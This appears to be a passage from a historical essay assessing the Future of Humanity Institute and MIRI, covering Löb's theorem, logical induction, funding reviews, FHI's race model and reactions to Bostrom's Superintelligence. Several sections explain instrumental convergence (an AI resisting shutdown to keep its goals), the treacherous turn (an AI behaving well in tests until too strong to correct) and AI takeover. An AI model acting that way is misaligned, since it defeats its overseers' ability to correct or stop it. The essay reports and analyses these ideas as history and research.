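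Ord did not think FHI's admirers should necessarily try to replace it. According to Ough, he said in his speech at the farewell gathering that perhaps nothing would take the place of that particular kind of organisation, and that perhaps this was okay. He pointed out that FHI had lasted far longer than the three years its first grant was meant to cover, and that its offspring were doing well.

He was speaking at a wake, where people try to be consoling, but his argument fits FHI's own idea of its purpose. If the institute existed to start new fields and hand them on, then the fields are what matter, and people can now study AI governance or existential risk without FHI. But FHI was also meant for topics that didn't have a field yet, and it was still taking up new ones near the end. Robert Long led a program there on whether AI systems could be conscious and what people would owe them if they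 were. The organisations that followed FHI mostly began with a subject already chosen, so they are less likely to notice the next new one. Sandberg apparently thought somebody might want to try again, because he ended his history with a chapter of advice called "So, you want to start another FHI?"

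## Judgments on the mathematics, and on the choice to specialise in it

MIRI gave up on its agent foundations team in 2024, and about two years later Resolution hired some of the same people to continue the work. Both decisions could be reasonable, because people judge this work by different standards and often don't say which one they are using.

A mathematician would probably ask whether MIRI's researchers proved anything new and interesting. Someone building a research field would care more about whether other people took up the ideas. Given MIRI's own purpose, a harder test is whether the work reduced the danger from AI more than MIRI could have by doing something else, and even a deep, widely cited theorem can fail it.

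In a 2013 LessWrong discussion called *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, people were already talking past each other about this. One participant defended MIRI's chances by comparing the problem to a rope that hardly anyone else was pulling on, so each extra pull counted for a lot. Another replied that they were "not assigning a low probability to progress" but to success, because if someone else built an unsafe AI first, it wouldn't matter that MIRI was 80 percent of the way to a safe one. That is too harsh if others can finish the remaining 20 percent, which is one reason influence matters even to someone who cares only about risk.

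### The Löbian obstacle

According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" if it builds a successor much like itself, which builds another, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) explains in about 20,000 words why this is hard for an agent that acts only on proofs.

To trust a successor that uses the same axioms, such an agent needs to know, for every statement, that if the statement is provable, it is true.

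That sounds harmless, since proofs are supposed to establish truths. Löb's theorem implies that it is disastrous when the proofs in question are the system's own. Let X be the claim "pressing the red button is safe", and suppose the AI's axioms imply that if X is provable, then X is true. The AI can then reason like this:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". Logicians know how to build such self-referring sentences in ordinary arithmetic.
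2. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then X" is provable too, because it is equivalent to L. It is also provable that L is provable, because a proof can be checked mechanically. Together these give a proof of X.
3. So if L is provable, X is provable. By the assumption about X, it follows that if L is provable, then X.
4. But that is just what L amounts to, so the AI has now proved L.
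5. Since L is provable, step 3 gives X.

The AI has proved that the button is safe without learning anything about it. It could prove "0 = 1" the same way, so a system that trusts all its own proofs in this way can prove anything, which makes its proofs worthless.

The theorem was decades old. MIRI's contribution was to notice that it caused trouble for self-modifying AI and to look for ways around it. The work resulted in a precise statement of the problem and some partial solutions.

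Its relevance to risk depends on whether a real AI would ever require proof. Armstrong, at FHI, pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit him with this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), but note that he did not show that such agents would keep their important properties from one version to the next.

Escaping the obstacle doesn't settle that question. If an AI were 99.9 percent sure that each new version was safe, and the risks were independent, its confidence that every version was safe would fall to about 37 percent after a thousand rewrites. Demski and colleagues sketch some first positive results for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. Twelve years after MIRI described the obstacle, one of its former researchers was still working out what should replace proof. That work started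 from a remark by someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, which was supposedly leaving the mathematics to MIRI.

Löb's theorem also turned out to be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose the two players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. It seems that each would wait forever for the other.

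But let X be "both programs cooperate". If X is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so X is true. This implication is the assumption Löb's theorem requires, so X is provable, and the programs cooperate. Patrick LaVictoire and others developed this idea at MIRI's April 2013 workshop. The argument assumes that the programs can search for proofs without limit, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended the argument to programs with limited resources.

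### Logical induction and related work

Ordinary probability theory deals well with uncertainty about a coin toss, but it assumes that you already know every logical consequence of what you know. The definition of pi fixes all its digits, so on this assumption you could never be unsure about any of them. In practice nobody can work out a digit that is far enough along, and it seems sensible to put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. MIRI called this logical uncertainty, and it was the area in which Soares rated MIRI's progress highest in 2015 and 2016.

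Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a solution in 2016, called logical induction. They imagined a market with a share for every mathematical claim. A share pays $1 if its claim is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is treated as the claim's probability, so a price of 10 cents means one in ten. The traders are computer programs that have to choose their bets reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A logical inductor is a way of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

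The far digits of pi show why this produces sensible probabilities. Suppose the market charges 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if a given digit is a 7. A trader that sells one share for each digit in a long series collects 20 cents every time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it makes 10 cents a digit on average, or about $100 after a thousand digits. It can continue forever, and it can limit its losses by not having too many bets open at once. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying instead. The market can avoid exploitation only if its prices settle near 10 cents and stay there until there has been time to compute the digit.

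This assumes that far digits of pi have no pattern that a fast program could spot. Mathematicians haven't even proved that all ten digits occur equally often. But if there were a pattern, some trader would use it, and the same definition would require the prices to reflect it eventually.

Garrabrant's team proved that a logical inductor exists by describing one. Roughly, it simulates more and more traders, combines their bets, and each day sets prices at which the combined trader can't profit. It also comes to trust its own future prices, at least approximately, which eases the problem of self-trust for beliefs.

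"Logical Induction" is probably the best mathematics the team produced, but it is still a long way from a safe AI. Its algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and its guarantees concern only the long run, so the probabilities it assigns could be badly wrong for the first billion steps. The algorithm also doesn't choose actions.

MIRI separately studied decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose. Suppose two identical copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma without reading each other's code. Each may reason that it can't affect what the other does, so both betray. MIRI's theories recommend cooperating, because both copies perform the same calculation and will get the same answer. This could matter for AI because it is easy to copy.

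In 2018, Demski and Garrabrant grouped these problems under the name embedded agency. Textbook theory treats an agent like a person playing a video game, who is outside the game's world and larger than it. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world. The phrase caught on among alignment researchers, but most of the problems it describes are unsolved.

### Open Philanthropy's review

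In 2016 Open Philanthropy made an unusual effort to assess the mathematics. MIRI picked five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the papers. Dewey, who had by then moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it could make AI safer.

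All three outsiders from the October 2013 strategy conversation were involved in the grant decision. Karnofsky helped make it, and Steinhardt and Amodei were among the advisers. They had doubted that MIRI had chosen the right technical work, and now they could examine what it had produced.

The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers thought that all of it together was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, though not all of that went on research. The main exception to the reviewers' judgment was a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on how proof-checking software could reason about systems like itself, which came out of the same line of research as the Löbian obstacle. Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for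 this paper because so few people had the right background, and that reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning dominates the field, and MIRI's leaders said they gave up on the team for lack of time.

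This concern predates 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's (2013) record of the October 2013 conversation, one speaker thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs. The speaker added that anyone designing for safety from the start would build something very different.

#### How fair the review was

Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, rather than one that tested MIRI's best work, because it wanted to know what another new researcher would add. This also excluded older papers that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, might have helped to write. Logical induction was the fifth result, but MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

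MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed in the time they had, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews are very weak evidence of how much progress it had made, but MIRI also couldn't easily have shown outsiders that it was succeeding, which is a serious handicap for anyone hoping to start a field.

Christiano had been thinking about such topics the longest and was usually the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. People who stay with a subject for years may also tend to be those who found it promising from the start.

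#### Why it gave money anyway

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000 for one year. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant so far and hoped to use it and other donations to double its research team again.

Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons were about the research. It was unsure of its verdict, and it wanted a few people to concentrate on how standard approaches to AI could go wrong, which MIRI seemed well suited to do. It also hoped that MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, announced that May, would turn out better.

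Other reasons for supporting MIRI were unrelated to the mathematics. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for explaining the alignment problem early and in detail, from 2001 onward. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI credit for helping to start the Center for Applied Rationality and for inspiring other researchers. Much of this was the kind of outreach and community building that MIRI had cut back in 2013 to make room for mathematics.

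That doesn't quite show that MIRI should have kept at it. Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem or afraid to be associated with it. MIRI may have been good at inspiring people who liked its style and bad at persuading AI researchers. If so, it made sense to leave that persuasion to FHI.

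#### The later grants

Open Philanthropy's support then grew quickly.

| Date | Amount | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Benefits other than the reviewed research, and uncertainty about that research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | A very positive review of logical induction, and less worry about appearing to endorse MIRI |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Pros and cons much as before, with the amount set by a committee |
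| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | The same |

Outsiders had not been able to review logical induction in 2016. A year later, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation examined it and was enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy (2017) had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It increased its support sooner than planned and aimed to fund about half of MIRI's budget.

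Even so, the advisers' views on balance left the funder sceptical, though it now saw a stronger case for thinking that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can believe this about research it expects to fail without contradicting itself. If success would be worth 100 times the cost, a 2 percent chance is enough to make the grant worthwhile.

The sums therefore don't show that Open Philanthropy's opinion of agent foundations was rising. They were for MIRI's general support, and by 2019 MIRI was also spending heavily on its mostly private second program. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes the basic pros and cons as similar to before. The foundation repeated this for the 2020 grant, which was by far the largest.

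The size of that grant is uncertain. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists it as $6,243,750. Open Philanthropy added money to the 2019 grant some months after making it, and may have done the same with this one. With the higher figure and a separate $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety, the grants come to $14.76 million. This fits the EA Forum's total of over $14.7 million by July 2022, so the higher figure is probably right.

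### Influence on other researchers

In 2013, MIRI hoped that clearly stated problems would attract mathematicians who had no particular interest in AI. It held five workshops that year for 35 researchers, including one at FHI's offices in Oxford. MIRI was pleased with the progress made there, but the workshops led to less independent work afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. Nearly all the participants were under 30, and few had published much. The most common complaint Muehlhauser heard from the top researchers he most wanted to work with was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that it would take them too much effort to understand.

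Muehlhauser could find related academic work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described, so researchers could treat many of them as ordinary problems in logic, economics or computer science. But he noticed that people who did so could work all day on something very close to what MIRI needed without producing anything of visible value to it. The researchers who had contributed most were thinking explicitly about AI. MIRI therefore still needed people who cared about the danger, which weakened one of its reasons for preferring mathematics.

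In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking for himself gave a more favourable assessment. He said that the agent foundations team felt like "a slam dunk at the time". He also said it had produced a lot of good research, and that many of its ideas, which he didn't name, had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI more broadly.

He is probably right about people who work on alignment, many of whom use MIRI's concepts even when they reject its conclusions. Signs of influence on the people who build AI systems are harder to find. The qualification "at the time" also matters, because a bet can be sensible when it is made and still fail. In 2024 MIRI's leaders decided that this one was unlikely to succeed soon enough.

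MIRI warmly thanked the team in the newsletter that announced the team's departure, but didn't review what the team had achieved. In the discussion below MIRI's announcement, one reader said a post-mortem on the agent foundations work would be really interesting. Another asked for one on the 2013 decision as well.

A post-mortem might help people decide which parts of the subject to abandon. One LessWrong commenter agreed with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI had been funding probably wouldn't yield much, but was optimistic about other theoretical research, such as singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. If the commenter is right, MIRI may have judged its own team's work correctly but been too pessimistic about theoretical research in general.

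### Looking back on the choice of 2013

To decide whether MIRI was right to specialise in mathematics, we have to compare what happened with something it could have done instead. People have since suggested several alternatives, and each depends on assumptions that nobody can now test.

#### Keeping the Summit

The simplest alternative was for MIRI to keep the Singularity Summit. One reader of the June 2024 newsletter imagined that the Summit could have grown into a huge annual event, as LessWrong had grown into a place to discuss AI, and given MIRI a lot of leverage for its new advocacy.

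For this to work, the conference would have had to keep growing under MIRI's management for ten years without taking too much time from its other work. MIRI would also have had to be willing to use it for publicity, and it might not have been, because until 2023 most people there feared that such publicity would speed up AI.

#### Working on machine learning

MIRI could also have chosen a different kind of technical research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy thought safety research was likely to be most effective when closely tied to cutting-edge machine learning. It was concerned that Jessica Taylor, a recent hire, was the only member of MIRI's staff with much practical experience with machine learning.

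If MIRI had started on this in 2013, it would have been three years ahead of its own later agenda, and its work would have been more relevant to the systems that companies went on to build. But it would have needed different people, because its reputation and Yudkowsky's work attracted mathematicians and philosophers. Open Philanthropy itself suspected that MIRI would have less of a comparative advantage in machine learning, where the big laboratories had better equipment and far more experience.

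#### Not trying to build a Friendly AI

The most ambitious criticism is Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai had questioned MIRI's priorities in 2013, and he now returned to what he considered the central debate, whether MIRI should have been planning to build a world-altering Friendly AI at all. He argued that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy. He expected MIRI's defenders to reply that nobody knew then how hard alignment was, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment proved easy.

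One of his reasons was that MIRI would have had to build its AI on contested answers to philosophical questions, such as what makes moral claims true, and he thought Yudkowsky was too confident about them. His main practical reason was that a small team could not be sure it had found every hidden problem. A careful team would never feel confident enough to switch the AI on, which would make the plan pointless, and switching it on anyway would be reckless.

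Dai compared this with cryptography, his own field. Researchers there have published proofs that a system was secure, only for someone to discover years later that a proof relied on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. Those problems were simpler, and a whole research community had every incentive to check the proofs. A secretive team in a hurry would presumably do worse. *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* had raised a similar doubt in 2013, about whether any team could get so many philosophical answers right, so this criticism isn't only hindsight.

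He also objected that the plan would have given a few people enormous power without everyone else's consent. He thought it had encouraged rivals such as DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race and had made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether MIRI had ever had such a plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about ten years. He remembered them trying to make technical progress, build a research field and improve the judgment of the people who would make the big decisions. Taylor recalled talk at MIRI of using an aligned AI for a single drastic act, such as melting the chips that other AI projects needed, but thought it was unclear how far MIRI expected to do this itself. Dai had first written that MIRI planned to "take over the world", but changed the wording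 after these objections. He still thought that Yudkowsky had been keener than anyone else at MIRI to help build such a system.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also replied, calling his response about a quarter devil's advocacy. He agreed that MIRI's plan was very bad but thought every other plan might be worse. A large international project, he argued, would probably overlook hidden problems too. It would also put a few people in a position to seize power, and most of the world might not want it to go ahead.

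Byrnes also distinguished the attempt to build a Friendly AI from the effort to publicise the danger. He doubted that MIRI's attempt had provoked anyone, and guessed that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had expected MIRI to fail. He thought publicity was a more likely cause of the race, though it had also helped create the alignment field. Dai's own example supports this. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. The talk was outreach, given long before the specialisation. If MIRI's talks and introductions sped up the race, that is a point in favour of cutting back on outreach in 2013.

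Most of Dai's other arguments concern what would have happened if MIRI had come close to building its AI. MIRI never did, so these arguments are weak reasons to regret the theorems. They do count against the 2013 choice to specialise in mathematics if, as Dai suspects, Yudkowsky's optimism about building a Friendly AI drew people away from something better.

Dai instead preferred to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more extraordinarily intelligent people, who could work on the problem as adults. Byrnes objected that most existing geniuses don't work on AI safety and that they have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, so producing more of them might simply speed everything up.

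The timing is also a problem. A child born from an embryo selected in 2014 would be about twelve in 2026, so the alternative needed AI to be delayed by decades. MIRI would have had to start arguing for a delay about ten years before ChatGPT made the public take an interest.

It isn't clear that MIRI stood in the way, either. One participant, who works on intelligence enhancement, thought Yudkowsky had rejected the idea only tepidly. The participant had recently met people who assumed MIRI was already working on it, and suggested that this assumption might have kept others out of the field.

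Dai asked why more people hadn't argued against MIRI's plan at the time. He wondered whether anyone's day job was to think strategically about how humanity should handle advanced AI and, if so, why they weren't trying to talk Yudkowsky out of the plan. Under the division of labor, many of the people with that job worked at FHI.

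## Judgments on FHI's strategy research

People have mostly judged FHI's strategy research by its influence, because its claims are harder to check than MIRI's theorems, which Open Philanthropy could ask computer scientists to assess. Nobody can test a claim about superintelligence until a superintelligence exists, or observe how the past twenty years would have gone without FHI.

FHI invented some ideas and brought ideas to people with power or money. It also gave academic form to ideas that were already circulating, by stating them precisely enough for outsiders to criticize and publishing them where scholars would look. Its admirers sometimes credit it with inventing ideas that it mainly clarified or passed on.

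### What FHI invented

Sandberg's final report, which he warned was neither unbiased nor complete, lists a dozen "basic concepts originally invented at FHI". They include existential risk, astronomical waste and exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to work out what unbuilt technologies could do. But Bostrom and Drexler brought these three ideas with them to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Bostrom published on existential risk in 2002 and on astronomical waste in 2003, and FHI marked both papers "pre-FHI" in its closing list. Drexler had been doing exploratory engineering since the 1980s and joined FHI in 2011.

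FHI has a better claim to credit for the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described in a 2016 paper. Suppose ten laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one publishes is about 40 percent, even though all ten mean well. Bostrom and his colleagues concluded that people in this position should defer to the group more than their own judgment suggests, or set up an institution to decide for everyone.

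FHI also produced some original numbers. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall asked how likely natural disasters were to wipe out humanity. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years. If the natural risk had been as high as one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The past may look safer than it was because only survivors can ask the question, but FHI had studied this bias for years and the three took it into account. Their result was a good reason for FHI to spend little time on asteroids, though it doesn't show how large the risks from human technology are.

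Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar at FHI, listed fourteen insights for which he thought FHI deserved significant credit. Ough repeated several of them in his 2024 article, describing FHI's staff as "at least partially responsible". Moorhouse noted that the phrase "existential risk" was not new but that, as he understood it, Bostrom was the first to propose using it in a principled way, for the loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's definition was an important contribution to the idea's academic form because it determines which disasters count as existential risks.

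A few of FHI's other claims sort out like this.

| Idea | Where it came from | Academic form | People with power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Bostrom, before FHI | A 2008 book of essays and many later papers | Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office, and Boris Johnson quoted him at the UN in 2021 |
| Whole brain emulation | Older than FHI | A technical roadmap in 2008 | Mostly reached scientists |
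| Information hazards (true information that can do harm) | FHI | Papers in 2011 and 2019 | FHI staff advised other organisations on their policies |
| AI governance | FHI and others | A research agenda in 2018 | Presentations to the British and European parliaments |

The last column shows little more than who paid attention, because a quotation in a prime minister's speech doesn't show that policy changed. Sandberg also claims less for FHI than his list of concepts suggests. He writes that FHI was often one of several early groups, and that many of its outside associates did most of the work of building the fields.

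### Two theses about goals

Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized" discussions already under way among people worried about AI. The word accurately describes the examples he gives, the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses.

Yudkowsky had been arguing for years for something like the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, he warned readers not to assume that other minds must resemble human ones. He wrote that an AI might neither love nor hate people but still have another use for their atoms.

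Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis and stated it carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Armstrong defended it in a 2013 paper by arguing that its opponents must accept a strong claim that few people want to defend. They would have to believe that there is some goal no highly intelligent machine could have, and that a whole society would fail to build a machine with that goal even if it tried for a million years.

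For the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom listed five things that agents with very different goals would have reason to do: stay in existence, keep their present goals, become smarter, improve technology and acquire resources. Most of this list came from *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. For example, he argued that unless its designers took great care, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off.

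FHI's contribution was to separate the two claims, qualify them and publish them in philosophy journals, where people could criticise each one without accepting or rejecting a whole outlook. This was useful partly because the claims establish less than people sometimes suppose. Someone can agree that a brilliant machine *could* care only about paperclips and still doubt that any likely way of training it would produce such a machine.

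Omohundro's robot must also take its off switch into account when it plans. Chess programs have beaten the best humans since the 1990s, and none has tried to stop anyone from switching it off, because they evaluate only moves on the board. The thesis matters for systems that plan in the wider world and have goals that extend some way into the future. Nobody had built a capable system of this kind when Bostrom and Omohundro were writing.

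### Asking the experts

FHI also tried to find out when such systems might arrive. Sandberg credits it with pioneering systematic surveys of experts on this question. The British AI researcher Donald Michie had already polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, but FHI helped make such surveys regular.

| Survey | People who answered | Date by which they gave human-level AI an even chance |
|---|---|---|
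| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 guests at an FHI conference | 2050 |
| Vincent Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from two conferences, a Greek AI society and a list of the most cited researchers | 2040 to 2050 |
| Katja Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors at two leading machine learning conferences | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI conferences | 2047 |

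The dates are not strictly comparable. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person, whereas Grace's group asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The guests in 2011 had chosen to attend a conference about advanced AI. Only about a fifth of the people Grace's group contacted in 2016 replied.

A bigger problem is that the experts in Grace's survey apparently had no settled view, and gave different answers depending on what the question brought to mind. When her group asked some respondents about the automation of every *occupation* instead of every task, the date by which they saw a 50% chance was more than 75 years later. Yet jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. The experts also expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but ChatGPT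 was writing passable ones in 2022.

Sandberg draws much the same lesson. He says the main finding was how little the experts agreed, and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts, individually or together. He still thinks it is useful to know what the field believes. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. In 2016 the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. These results made it harder to claim that only philosophers and science fiction readers worried about such outcomes, so the surveys were probably more useful for outreach than for forecasting.

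### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice*, which two FHI researchers wrote with Shulman of MIRI, has a better claim to originality. Economists had long modelled patent races, but this paper models a race in which the winner's carelessness can also kill the losing teams.

In the model, each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Its speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team builds the AI, and the chance that the AI is safe equals that team's level of care. For example, a team with a skill of 0.9 and a care level of 0.3 has a speed of 0.6. If it wins, there is a 30 percent chance that all goes well and a 70 percent chance of disaster for everyone.

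Suppose two teams have skills of 0.9 and 0.7. Both know this, and each thinks that losing would be as bad as a disaster. The weaker team can reach a speed of 0.7 by taking no care, so the stronger team can be sure of winning only if it keeps its care just below 0.2. It does so, and the chance of disaster is about 80 percent, although neither team wants one.

How much the teams dislike each other makes a large difference. Suppose each team now thinks a safe AI built by its rival would be half as good as one of its own. The stronger team can then set its level of care at 0.4. If the weaker team stays behind, it has a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth half as much as winning safely, for an expected value of 0.2. To win, it would have to reduce its own care to 0.2, which would give it an expected value of no more than 0.2. It therefore gains nothing by taking less care, and the chance of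 disaster falls to 60 percent.

More competitors make disaster more likely, because the best two teams are then likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. If the teams also hate losing as much as disaster, the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent.

Surprisingly, disaster is more likely when the two bitter rivals know everyone's skill, including their own, than when they know no one's. Without that information, each settles on 0.5 of care, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With it, the chance rises to 67 percent. A team that can't see its rivals only slightly improves its chance of winning with each bit of care it gives up, but one that can see a rival close behind knows exactly how much care it must give up to stay ahead.

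Applying this result directly would be dangerous. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so all they can do with information about each other is race harder. Real teams might use it to check that everyone was keeping a promise to slow down, and the halt that MIRI now wants depends on such checks. The model also leaves out governments, customers and courts, and assumes that taking care always slows a team down. It explains how sensible people could end up taking terrible risks, but its percentages apply only within the model.

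### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was FHI's most successful attempt to reach people with power. Much of its subject was older than the book. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good had suggested that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".

Bostrom proposed that the speed at which a system improves equals the design effort going into it divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system does most of the design work itself, that effort grows as the system gets smarter. If the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential, and a system that doubles its ability every year will be about a thousand times as capable after ten years. But if the difficulty grows as fast as the system's ability, the system improves at a constant rate. The equation makes clear what people disagree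 about, though it doesn't settle which of these will happen.

He also described what he called the treacherous turn. A weak AI with bad goals has reason to behave well, because people will otherwise correct it or shut it down. It might misbehave only once it is too strong for them to do either. Its good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence that it was safe.

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. Sandberg thinks the book helped start a worldwide conversation about AI. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* gives it the same credit, but it summarizes Sandberg's report, so it isn't independent evidence. AI was also improving quickly in those years, and people would have talked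 about it anyway, though perhaps less about extinction.

The effect on funding is easier to trace. Musk recommended the book in August 2014, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. His money funded most of that institute's first round of grants, including FHI's $1.8 million. Ough calls Musk's donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, though MIRI's donors had been paying for such work for years in much smaller amounts. The book was probably at least one of Musk's reasons for giving, though the dates don't prove it.

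#### Did the warning encourage the builders?

In December 2015 Musk and Altman, two of the book's best-known admirers, founded OpenAI with several others to build the technology the book warned about. Ough raises the possibility that people like Altman would have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. A reader who learns that whoever builds the first superintelligence may decide the whole future could conclude that nobody should build one yet, or that he should build it first. According to FHI's own race model, each additional team that tries to be first makes disaster more likely.

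However, the race had started before the book. Demis Hassabis and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, and he spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, more than three years before *Superintelligence* came out. Google had also bought the company before the book's publication. So the book can't have given DeepMind's founders the idea for their company, though it may have affected when OpenAI appeared and who paid for it. It may also have made OpenAI's founders more careful than the people who would otherwise have started a similar company later. Whether the book did more harm or good depends partly on which of these effects was larger, and nobody knows how to measure them.

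When Ough asked whether FHI had been a success, Bostrom compared the question to asking whether the French Revolution was good or bad. He said it was too early to tell, because reactions to FHI's ideas would lead to counter-reactions, and so on. He was more confident that FHI had helped people reflect on these questions sooner. His answer is fair, but it would also excuse a book that had done great damage.

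### Drexler's objection

Drexler, Bostrom's colleague at FHI, disagreed with him about what advanced AI would look like. Much of *Superintelligence*, like Bostrom's earlier example of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, concerns a single system with its own goals that might escape and take over. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler made the case for specialised AI services. He expected companies to prefer them because they fit how engineers normally work and what customers pay for. In his view, AI could still speed up AI research, but through many tools used by many people, without one program having to rewrite itself.

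Drexler finished the report just before large language models took off, and Sandberg thinks it anticipated many later developments. In some ways it did. Developers train these models to predict text and then to give answers that people like, and nobody writes a goal into them. Several companies sell competing models, and millions of people use separate copies for separate tasks. Seth Baum, who runs a research group on global catastrophic risks, told Ough that AI seemed to be heading toward many systems, which made the paperclip style of forecast look outdated. He thought it a little harsh to call that forecast a mistake, because Bostrom had made it before any meaningful AI existed.

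Drexler was less accurate about specialisation. A single language model can translate a contract, debug a program and explain a blood test, so companies have built general systems and adapted them to particular jobs, instead of combining narrow services to get general ability. They have also been turning the models into agents after all, because customers will pay for a system that can carry out a long task unsupervised.

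Baum also said the technology might change direction and make FHI's old ideas seem correct again. By late 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted outside human control, this appeared to have happened at least in part. None of this shows that a single AI will take over, but it does mean that people can't rely on Drexler's alternative. It may be a better description of what would be sensible to build than of what companies build.

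### Longtermism and eugenics

The harshest critics of FHI object to its values. In April 2024 the Guardian published a long article on FHI's "toxic and contested legacy" under the headline "Eugenics on steroids". The student newspaper Cherwell repeated the accusation in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. In an earlier headline, the Guardian had called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", which Ough thought made much of a single donation.

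The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* includes human genetic enhancement and transhumanism in "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies", and describes them as especially harmful in combination with AI. The Center, an American organisation, has long campaigned against genetically modifying future children, so it was unlikely to approve of FHI's early work.

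Émile Torres and other critics argue that a form of eugenics motivated longtermism. Besides Bostrom's old email, they can cite his 2002 paper on existential risks, in which he discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that civilisation would suffer if less intellectually talented people had more children. He did not expect this to matter much, because evolution is slow and IQ scores had been rising. Critics can also cite his later work with Shulman, which estimated how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos.

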